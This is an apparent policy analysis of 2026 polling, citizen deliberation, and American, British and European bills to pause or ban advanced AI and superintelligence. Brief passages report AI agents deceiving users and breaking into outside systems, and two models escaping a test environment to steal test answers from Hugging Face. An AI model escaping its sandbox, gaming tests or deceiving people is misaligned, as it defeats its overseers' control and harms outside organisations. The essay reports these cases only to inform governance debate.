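In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research group that polls on AI, tested how much support for a ban depends on the alternative. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online panels that people choose to join, with a margin of error of 4.2 points (full wording in the institute's *AI Toplines*, 2026). The "ban" was really a moratorium, since it would make building systems more powerful than existing ones illegal "for the time being", until research proved them safe. The "guardrails" would require companies to take safety and security measures and to include protections against extreme risks in their models.

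| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% |
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% |

The same people answered all three questions, so at least 42 percent of them chose the ban in one pairing but not in the other. A voter who likes guardrails best and no regulation least would answer this way, so the answers are consistent. But a campaigner could quote the first row as proof that Americans want to stop AI, while a company could use the second to claim the opposite.

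The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets support for the ban mostly as opposition to leaving AI unregulated. It found a similar pattern for data centres. Fifty-seven percent would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one with no AI rules, but only 38 percent would if there were rules.

However, the guardrails option described protections that would prevent AI "from evading human control", without mentioning that nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. A voter who believed the description had little reason to prefer a ban. In the same poll, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it. If guardrails turned out not to work, many of the 66 percent might prefer to wait.

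### After the incidents of summer 2026

Over the summer of 2026, multiple reports described AI agents breaking into outside computer systems and deceiving users. In September, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68 percent of respondents supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. Support was 63 percent among Republicans and 72 percent among Democrats.

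The question combined two policies, so the responses can't show whether people would support the permanent ban by itself. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, also defines superintelligence broadly enough to include systems that merely match human abilities across a wide range of tasks. Many voters who heard the word probably imagined something far more powerful.

The June poll had already found 63 percent for a temporary ban when the alternative was no regulation, so the incidents may not explain the 68 percent. Opinion on speed doesn't show a jump either. In May, 71 percent of Americans told The Economist and YouGov that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and AP-NORC found 64 percent in September. Different pollsters and wording could explain that difference, so it isn't good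 evidence that concern fell. The Rutgers researchers found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026, but much of that increase may have come before the summer.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September 2026, reports that most Americans feared AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. This is closer to the June results than to support for a permanent ban.

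### AI with subjective experience

People might object to building a technology out of concern for the thing being built. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed AI researchers and members of the public in May 2024 about AI systems that could perceive the world from their own point of view and feel pleasure or pain. One statement in the survey was that developers should never choose to build such systems.

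Respondents answered on a scale from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"), where −1 meant "somewhat disagree" and 0 meant neither. Researchers averaged −0.70 and the public averaged 0.20. The public was split, with 41 percent agreeing and 31 percent disagreeing. Among researchers, 17 percent agreed and 59 percent disagreed.

The public sample was 825 American adults recruited through Prolific, a paid survey website, and matched to the population by sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Dreksler and colleagues recruited researchers by emailing a random selection of people who had published at leading AI venues in 2022. Of the 9,407 who received the email, 582 (6.2 percent) took part. The email did not reveal the topic, so people with strong views about machine consciousness had no special reason to reply. But the sample represents published researchers in general, who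 may think differently from the much smaller group building frontier models. Each person saw only seven of the fourteen statements about policy and risk, so each statement's average is based on roughly half the sample.

The public was less willing to support a law. 31 percent agreed that governments should ban such systems, and 41 percent disagreed. Some people apparently think developers have a moral duty not to build a machine that can feel but don't want the state to enforce it, which is close to Kitcher's view of harmful research. Earlier researchers found majority support for banning "sentient" AI, so the choice of term may matter here too. The answers also don't show whom people wanted to protect, because 59 percent of the public thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity.

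### Adding a cost to the question

Some poll questions mention that caution can slow development. In a 2025 poll reported in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77 percent of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23 percent wanted companies to develop it quickly, even if that led to mistakes. Gallup found that 80 percent favoured putting safety first even if development slowed, according to Demand Progress' *Instead of Listening to Americans* (2025).

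Demand Progress, a group that campaigns for AI rules, polled 1,700 registered voters in September 2025. Its *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) reports that 79 percent wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, but only 57 percent wanted more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress". The two questions differ in other ways, so the mention of slower progress may not explain the whole 22-point gap.

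"Slower progress" is also a very vague description of what respondents would give up. A respondent might accept a year's delay to a better chatbot but refuse a year's delay to a cancer drug. Pollsters could ask about each delay in exchange for a stated reduction in risk, and see where people change their minds. Even then, respondents can agree to a sacrifice in a survey without having to make it.

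### Cambridge decides about a laboratory

Poll respondents usually answer within seconds and can't question an expert. Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave eight residents several months to question experts during a dispute over recombinant DNA. In 1976 Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for experiments requiring the second-highest level of physical containment. Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings, and in July the city council asked for a three-month halt to these experiments, which it later extended.

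The city manager appointed the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise on the danger to public health. He chose its members himself, rather than by lot, to get a mixture of residents. They included a physician, an engineer and a nurse, but nobody who did recombinant DNA research. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony from scientists on both sides, and held a mock trial in which opposing scientists questioned each other while the members acted as the jury.

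In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under the federal guidelines, with additional safeguards such as a city committee to oversee it. The council made the recommendations law the next month and banned experiments that needed the highest level of containment. The board also wrote that scientists could not use the value of knowledge to justify a risk to the public unless informed citizens were willing to accept that risk. This is close to the collective consent Häggström wants for AI, although here the elected council made the final decision.

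The board showed that people without specialist training could follow a technical dispute and write detailed conditions for a project. The board is weaker evidence of what the whole city would have decided, because one official picked the members. The members also had an easier question than a panel on superintelligence would have, because they were judging one laboratory in their own city and could rely on federal guidelines that scientists had spent more than a year developing.

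### Denmark's consensus conferences

Denmark made lay panels a regular part of its technology policy. From 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, an advisory body set up by parliament, held "consensus conferences" of about 14 citizens. Organisers chose them from volunteers to get a mix of ages, occupations and education. Each panel spent two weekends learning about the subject and writing its own questions. It then heard experts in public for several days and wrote a report that all its members could accept.

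This design partly answers Hansson's objection that people who give informed consent can only judge a finished proposal. The first conference was about gene technology in industry and agriculture, and parliament afterwards left genetically modified animals out of its first biotechnology research programme. The lay panel may have influenced what the state paid scientists to develop, though politicians had other reasons for caution at the time.

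Fourteen people are too few to represent a country. If 60 percent of the population would support a project after hearing all the evidence, a panel of 14 people chosen at random would still have a 31 percent chance of lacking a majority in favor. With 60 members, the chance falls to about 7 percent. Requiring consensus can also hide a disagreement that legislators would want to know about.

### Deliberation about AI

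In *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, Reber (2025) notes that recent citizens' assemblies have been mostly European and mainly about climate, and that senior American politicians of both parties have shown little interest in them. Belgium, however, convened a panel on AI in early 2024. Its 60 randomly selected residents met over three weekends and drafted recommendations on European policy.

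Deliberative polls, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, use larger groups. Organisers survey a random sample, give participants balanced briefing papers, let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey to measure how opinions changed. In 2023 Meta and Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford held one on AI chatbots with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants tended to become somewhat more positive about AI. But they discussed questions such as where a chatbot should get its information and how human it should seem, so the change is weak evidence of whether they would want companies to train more powerful models.

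Reber regards deliberative polls as interactive surveys, because participants don't write proposals together as members of an assembly do. For a decision about building AI, whether a poll counts as a survey may matter less than who writes the options. If the organisers offer only a ban or no regulation, participants will have the same problem as the voters in June 2026, however long they deliberate. An assembly could add a third option and ask engineers whether the promised guardrails would work.

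## Which AI laws and bills reach development

In the June 2026 poll, two-thirds of likely voters preferred guardrails on AI companies to a temporary ban on more powerful systems. Legislators have mostly chosen guardrails too. The main AI laws in Europe and the American states require companies to study and report the risks of their models, but allow them to train more capable ones. Three bills would go further. One would halt the construction of AI data centres in the United States, another would ban superintelligence there, and the third would ban it in Britain.

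| Stage | Enacted | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | EU ban on scraping faces for recognition databases | US data centre moratorium; UK monitoring of computing power |
| Training | EU risk duties for the largest models | US and UK bans on superintelligence; US pause on advanced AI |
| Internal deployment | California's reports on companies' own use of their models | UK ban on automated AI research |
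| Release | EU duties; frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | US federal approval; Anthropic's proposed power to block dangerous deployments |
| Use | EU banned practices | UK offence of operating a superintelligence |

### Europe and the American states

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans several practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and reading employees' emotions at work. The bans, which took effect in February 2025, cover selling, supplying and using such systems, but not research on them. One ban also restricts an input to development, because it forbids selling or using AI systems that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet, which is how Clearview got its photos.

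The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. But it has special rules for general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which it presumes to carry a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Under the Commission's guidance, a model's life cycle begins with its main training run, so some of this work should start before the model goes on the market.

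These duties have applied since August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine companies that neglect them. It can also make a company withdraw a model from the European market, but companies don't need its permission to start a training run.

California's frontier law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Those developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risks of using a model inside the company. They must also send the state regular summaries of those internal risks. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

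New York's law was stricter at first. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

In 2026, Anthropic proposed a stronger power that would let the government block dangerous deployments, similar to the rule New York gave up. But companies would still decide what to train, and officials would judge models only after they were trained.

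### Using one model to build the next

For most products, it is fairly easy to say when building ends and use begins. A car company does not build next year's car by driving a prototype around a track. The line is less clear for AI, because a company that uses a new model to work on its own code may also be building its next model.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs part of a letter from the government's AI Security Institute (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute wrote that AI companies "are now using AI to build their next models", and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. It was highly uncertain how far this could go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement.

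When a company uses a model to do AI research, it is deploying one model internally and developing another. A law that applies only once a model is released covers neither activity. If AI is doing much of the research, even a seemingly modest rule on internal use could slow development more than a rule on training.

AI models can also do harm during testing. In several incidents in 2026, models broke into other organisations' computer systems while their developers were testing them before release. A ban that began at field testing, like the ABM Treaty's, would start too late to prevent some of the danger, and satellites could not help enforce it.

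The boundary between development and use is no clearer after release, because other companies can train a published model further. Under the Commission's guidance, a company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as the developer of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This rule is workable for deciding who must file the required documents, but it is a poor measure of danger, since a small amount of extra training can remove a model's safeguards.

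### Stopping the data centres

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in March 2026. The bill would halt the construction and upgrading nationwide of AI data centres, which AI companies can't do without. The Senate referred it to its commerce committee the day Sanders introduced it.

The bill covers any site where a company develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. Inspectors can apply this second test without finding out what the computers are doing, which addresses one of Korzekwa's worries about an AI halt. But the test would also cover a large scientific supercomputer that isn't used for AI.

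Before construction could resume, Congress would have to pass other laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses, share the industry's wealth with the public, and stop new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment. Local communities would get a veto over each project. One of these laws would also have to state expressly that the moratorium was over.

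Some of these conditions have little to do with whether a model is safe. Congress might agree on how to test dangerous models years before it agreed on how to divide the profits, and construction would remain illegal in the meantime.

The sponsors wanted time for politics as well as for safety research. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) presents the bill as a way "to give democracy a chance to catch up". The announcement reports that more than 100 local moratoria on data centres are already in place and that 12 states are considering statewide ones.

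Companies could still train models in their existing data centres. They also use those data centres to answer customers' questions, so the halt would limit both development and use, and each company would decide which to cut back. A firm that feared losing its lead might well keep training and raise its prices.

To keep companies from building abroad instead, the bill would ban exports of chips and other hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. These would have to cover such things as union jobs and local vetoes, so hardly any country would qualify at first, including allies.

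### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Six months later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, this time targeting the models rather than the buildings. Their reasons included the summer's incidents and the companies' unfulfilled promises to pause, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office.

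The bill's central definition changed between its announcement on 3 September and its introduction on 23 September. The summary that Sanders and Casar first published included systems that match people or could easily be modified to do so. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the introduced text is narrower. It covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

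Nobody could build or deploy such a system. The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, which its summary defines as systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

The condition for ending this moratorium depends more on administration than on safety. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and approving weak rules. The charter system would matter more in the long run because it would require companies to get permission before they build, much as British scientists must before they work on human embryos.

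People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the firm. Sanders and Casar call the prison term similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but that penalty is harsher, with a minimum sentence of 25 years.

Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. But some employees of AI companies endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

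### The British bill

The campaign group ControlAI wrote a bill against superintelligence with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*). The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a short speech for a new law (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was set for 13 November.

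Sobel's bill seems to closely follow the campaign's draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes a definition from the bill that matches the draft's almost word for word. It also describes the same criminal offences, controls on earlier steps, and duty to seek a treaty. The finer details below come from the draft and could differ in Parliament's version.

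The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

It would be a crime to work intentionally to develop such a system, or to act with reckless disregard for the risk of developing one. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show that the risk was substantial and that the developer either failed to consider it properly or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge would not have. This is unusual because taking some risks would be a crime even if nothing went wrong. A court would have to decide how much risk is too much, the question Nozick left open, though two presumptions would help it decide.

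The draft lists four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Each counts only when an AI can do it without meaningful human direction. If a company's work materially improves one of these skills, the court presumes a substantial risk. If the company also ignored the government's required precautions, that establishes recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

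The court could take a developer's extra precautions into account, but only those meant to prevent a superintelligence from coming into existence. A company could get credit for filtering hacking manuals out of its training data, but not for keeping a system in a sealed building after training it without restrictions.

A good purpose would be no defence to the intentional offence, and neither would following a company safety policy. Someone who set out to build a superintelligence to cure cancer would be as guilty as someone who wanted to sell it to an army. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, applies a test of purpose. ControlAI's choice to disregard purpose makes sense if the danger lies in the system and not in its owner's plans. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, instead includes a frontier system's anticipated benefits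 in its definition of acceptable risk mitigation.

ControlAI would also ban automated AI research, with the same penalties as for building a superintelligence. The ban would cover AI systems that choose hypotheses, design training methods, run experiments or design specialised chips with "material autonomy". A system has that autonomy if it influences research aims or methods that no person has specified or approved before each material stage.

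A company could therefore keep its AI researchers if an engineer signed off every stage. The draft says that "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement doesn't count when judging the four dangerous skills, but it has no such wording for research. The company might stay within the law even if the engineer approved hundreds of plans a day without understanding them. This seems to be the largest gap in the draft, because it concerns the activity that the AI Security Institute's letter described.

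An individual could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would have to order the model destroyed, along with the code and equipment behind it. Ministers could order a company to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, even if it had broken no rule. Inspectors could test a model without letting the company watch, so that the company could not train its next model to pass the same test.

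The draft's clause on fines for ignoring the required precautions mistakenly refers to the subsection on how often a minister must review the evidence.

### Two definitions and one model

OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that Astra could qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Whether Astra counts as a superintelligence depends on which country's bill is used to define the term.

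| System | American bill | British draft |
|---|---|---|
| Beats people at most mental work, but could not get past the police or the army | Yes | No |
| Could cripple police and military networks, but does little else well | Probably not | Yes |
| Astra | Depends on which people and which tasks count | Depends on how much damage it could do to the state |

The American bill would be hard to apply because a court would have to decide which humans to use as the standard for "human" performance. Astra would outperform an average adult at most written tasks, from translating a contract to writing a computer program. It would have much more difficulty outperforming the best specialist in each field, at least in some fields. The court would also have to decide how to count tasks, since AI is better at those with a clear question and a checkable answer. If the court chose the average adult, the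 ban would cover Astra, which is already on sale, and the new department might have to supervise its destruction.

Under the British draft, a model that could get into government systems and do lasting damage might count as a superintelligence even if it were poor at unrelated tasks, because the test doesn't depend on general intelligence. Breaking into a company's network would not be enough, since a frontier model that can do that still can't defeat the police. The government could test for these abilities more directly than it could test whether a model is cleverer than people, though nobody could safely run the most important experiment.

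The definition of superintelligence might hardly matter to a company training Astra's successor in Britain, because the draft treats work designed to improve a precursor skill as work that facilitates superintelligence. Deliberately making the next model better at hacking autonomously could therefore be a crime, even if the model fell far short of being able to defeat the state. The draft would cover ordinary frontier development, which makes it much broader than its title suggests.

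Other bills use different definitions. A 2025 US Senate bill describes systems that can work alone for long periods, match or exceed human thinking in most domains and potentially modify themselves to escape control, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. To meet the definition in an earlier amendment of Sobel's, a system had to be able to compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Everyday usage doesn't settle what the word means either. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that AI would be renamed "super intelligence".

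### The trouble with counting operations

Regulators can apply a compute threshold without arguing about how intelligent a model is. A company can estimate how many operations a training run will need before it starts, and a regulator can check the estimate against the chips the company used. If 10,000 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second, they will reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 29 days and 10<sup>26</sup> in about 290.

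But the number of operations used to train a model is an increasingly poor guide to what it can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Outsiders had typically overestimated how many operations the models took.

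Those models fall below California's threshold for a frontier model, although some were among the most capable in the world when they came out. Anthropic may still have duties under California's law if it has trained a model above the threshold, because parts of the law apply to the developer. Kaplan's statement doesn't show whether the models also fall below 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold in European law and the Sanders–Casar pause. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would be presumed risky under European law and covered by the Sanders–Casar pause, but it would not count as a frontier model in California.

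Lowering the compute threshold would help only for a while. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year and less than 10<sup>25</sup> after three years. A legislature could keep lowering the threshold, but the law would then cover more and more harmless models and the small companies that make them.

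Testing what a model can do would be more accurate, but the test may come too late, as Häggström warned. The British draft has this problem, because a company might learn only after training that a dangerous skill had improved, although the court would judge what the company should have foreseen. Developers can partly avoid this by testing smaller versions first and pausing training to test, but an ability may not appear until late in training.

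The European approach is a reasonable compromise. Its threshold creates only a presumption, so a developer can argue that a model above it is not especially risky, and the Commission can include a smaller model that is. This works for a duty to assess risks, but a criminal ban is harder to write that way because people need to know before they act whether the act is a crime.

Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies use it to run the experiments that lead to better methods. A cap on a company's total compute might therefore slow progress even if a cap on each training run would not. This is the best technical argument for the data centre bill, which does not define which models are dangerous.

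### Objections and replies

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, has argued against rules aimed at AI itself. In 2023 its vice president, Daniel Castro, advised governments to regulate sectors instead of technologies, and performance instead of process. A hospital regulator, for example, would set an accuracy standard for reading X-rays, which a company could meet with any software. On this view, limits on training burden everyone because of harms that only some uses cause.

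ITIF's advice is good for X-rays, but it assumes that a regulator can wait until a product enters a sector and then measure how well it does. Sobel told Parliament that AI promised vast benefits for science and medicine, but that superintelligence would be "an entity in its own right" rather than a tool, able to copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. If he is right, no sector's regulator would get the chance to set a standard. ITIF's advice would still be better for the many models that are not dangerous in this way, some of which the American pause would also stop.

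Opponents of sweeping limits also argue that China would keep developing AI while the United States stopped. Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan had negotiated nuclear arms control with Mikhail Gorbachev. "I think we can do that again now," he told Cappelletti. His bill would make an international ban American policy and support it with export controls. But Reagan kept his missiles until the Soviet Union had agreed to give up its own, whereas the bill's domestic ban would take effect whether or not China had agreed. The United States could therefore lose its lead before there was a treaty.

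The British bill is even more limited in this respect, because it would not apply to work done wholly abroad, and most of the leading companies are American or Chinese. ControlAI describes it as a first step towards an international agreement, which the bill would legally require ministers to seek.

In September, the British government said that the bill was not the "right approach" but that it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). A year earlier, a minister had told the House of Lords that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and that existing rules already regulated AI (Parallel Parliament, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). Those rules mostly govern how people use AI, so they are a weak answer to a bill about building it. In October, the government still could not agree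 on how far new rules should go or which risks they should address, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

Sobel has supported a narrower measure, a "kill switch" that would let ministers shut down dangerous AI. He still thinks it is necessary, but argued on PoliticsHome that it doesn't settle what to do about systems more capable than the safety engineers in charge of them. A switch is only useful if someone notices the danger in time and the system can't stop them from using it. Both conditions are at least plausible for today's models, so it makes sense to pass a kill switch law now, whatever Parliament decides about superintelligence.

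Private members' bills rarely become law without the government's support. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Burnham on 11 September to ask him to back this one and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement.

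## Who could decide whether to build more powerful AI, and how

The American and British bills on superintelligence have little chance of passing soon, and neither could stop a laboratory in China. For now, each company decides what to train. A government, a group of governments or the public could make that decision instead. The table shows how a halt would begin and end under the main proposals.

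| Decider | Whom it binds | Whom it answers to | What starts a halt | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Itself | Its board and investors | Its own finding that a model is too dangerous | Its own finding that its controls are good enough |
| The US government | Companies in the United States | Voters and courts | AI that can replace human programmers | Low estimated risk, or China catching up |
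| States led by the US and China | Most countries, by agreement or pressure | Their own governments | The treaty taking effect | Proven safety methods |
| The public | Everyone the law covers | Nobody above it | The law taking effect | Scientific consensus and public support |

Whoever decides could err by allowing a dangerous model or by blocking a safe one. A company that allows a dangerous model will harm people who had no say in the decision, and a worldwide treaty that blocks a safe one may delay better medicine for everyone by years.

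### Companies that promise to pause

OpenAI has promised to stop development if it reaches "critical", the highest level of risk in its safety policy, and to resume only once it has better safeguards. In July 2026 two of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts thought this might count as critical, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did. Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the pledge played any part in the pause.

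A company can also withdraw a promise. Anthropic pledged in 2023 to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited that decision in a November statement against the company, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

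Anthropic now argues for a joint pause in AI development. *When AI builds itself*, which it published in June 2026, warns that AI may become able to design its own successors. The paper says that a company pausing alone would do little except change who is in the lead. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Laboratories in several countries would have to agree on what starts and ends the pause and who settles disputes. They would also need a way to check on each other, which would be hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

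This is a reasonable account of the problem, but it also means every company can carry on until someone else builds the system of checks. Anthropic has since shown that a leading company can slow down a little by itself. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in November the company delayed the start of training its next model until at least January.

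In July, employees of rival companies jointly asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). More than 1,300 had signed by 4 August, when the congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) endorsed the request in a public statement. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed. The signatories wanted to be able to pause later, but they did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

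In November Pachocki proposed a trigger, based on pretraining loss, that each company could adopt on its own. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would set common limits on how well a model could predict text, and none would train a model past a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but pointed out that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore respect the limit and still make its models much more capable.

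Even with a better measure, the company itself would decide whether it was ready to cross the limit. In September, Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time, when a slower race would favour whoever was ahead. State lawmakers were more willing to rely on the companies, whether because they were less suspicious or more desperate. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state AI laws asked the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately.

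### Four options for the US government

A government can bind every company on its territory, including those that would never volunteer. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, describes four ways the US government could do this. The group would start with the simplest and move to the harder ones as officials gained experience.

The simplest option is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. People could keep using their chatbots, and companies would keep their revenue. Engineers could still find cheaper ways to run existing models, and companies might produce training data in advance and use it as soon as the pause ended.

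Officials could then let companies resume training with a small part of their computing power. For example, a company might have to spend at least 70 percent of its computing power on customers and 25 percent on safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Outside auditors would check these percentages. They would find it hard to tell safety research from ordinary research, so the company would have to publish the code and results of all the work it counted as safety research. If it used that computing power to improve its products, its competitors could copy the improvements.

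But publication could make the safety research less useful, because companies would keep their newest methods out of it. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5 percent and raise it once auditors had learned which details to exempt.

Instead of rationing computers, the government could restrict companies to older models for AI research, for instance those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would have little effect if AI speeds up research only slightly, but would slow research a great deal if the speedup is enormous. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve could therefore accept the same rule. The public would also have time to find a model's faults before it helped design the next one. Auditors would have to recognise what counts as AI research, but they could check a training date much more easily than the "material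 autonomy" in the British draft.

The most ambitious option limits the risk itself. Several independent assessors would get the same access as employees and estimate the chance that the company's work over a given future period would cause a catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and enforce a maximum. The project's example is 1 percent a month for each company. If three companies each ran that risk independently for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 42 percent. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. The project acknowledges that its limit is very high. It chose the limit for an illustrative scenario, with the same figures as Gan's, in which going at full speed carries a 75 percent risk. Such a lax limit makes sense only if the government can't slow the race any further.

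Unlike a fixed share of computing power, a risk limit would reward a company for using safer methods. The fixed share would also provide most of its extra time early, when models are weaker. The project would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and AI can do more of the safety research.

The project is confident that the government should slow development sharply once companies would rather fire all their programmers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. In the summer, they disagreed about whether to slow down sharply immediately, but all wanted to start trials.

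### A treaty led by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a worldwide halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. The United States and China would lead a coalition through an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. A council of two could react quickly, but most of the people it is meant to protect have no vote in either country.

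Nobody could train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in European law. Training with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, so nobody could train another model of that size, though people could keep running existing ones.

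To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, power consumption and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. Anyone who wanted more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide would have to keep the chips in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would need about five years to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> limit, so the coalition could tolerate one small hidden cluster at first.

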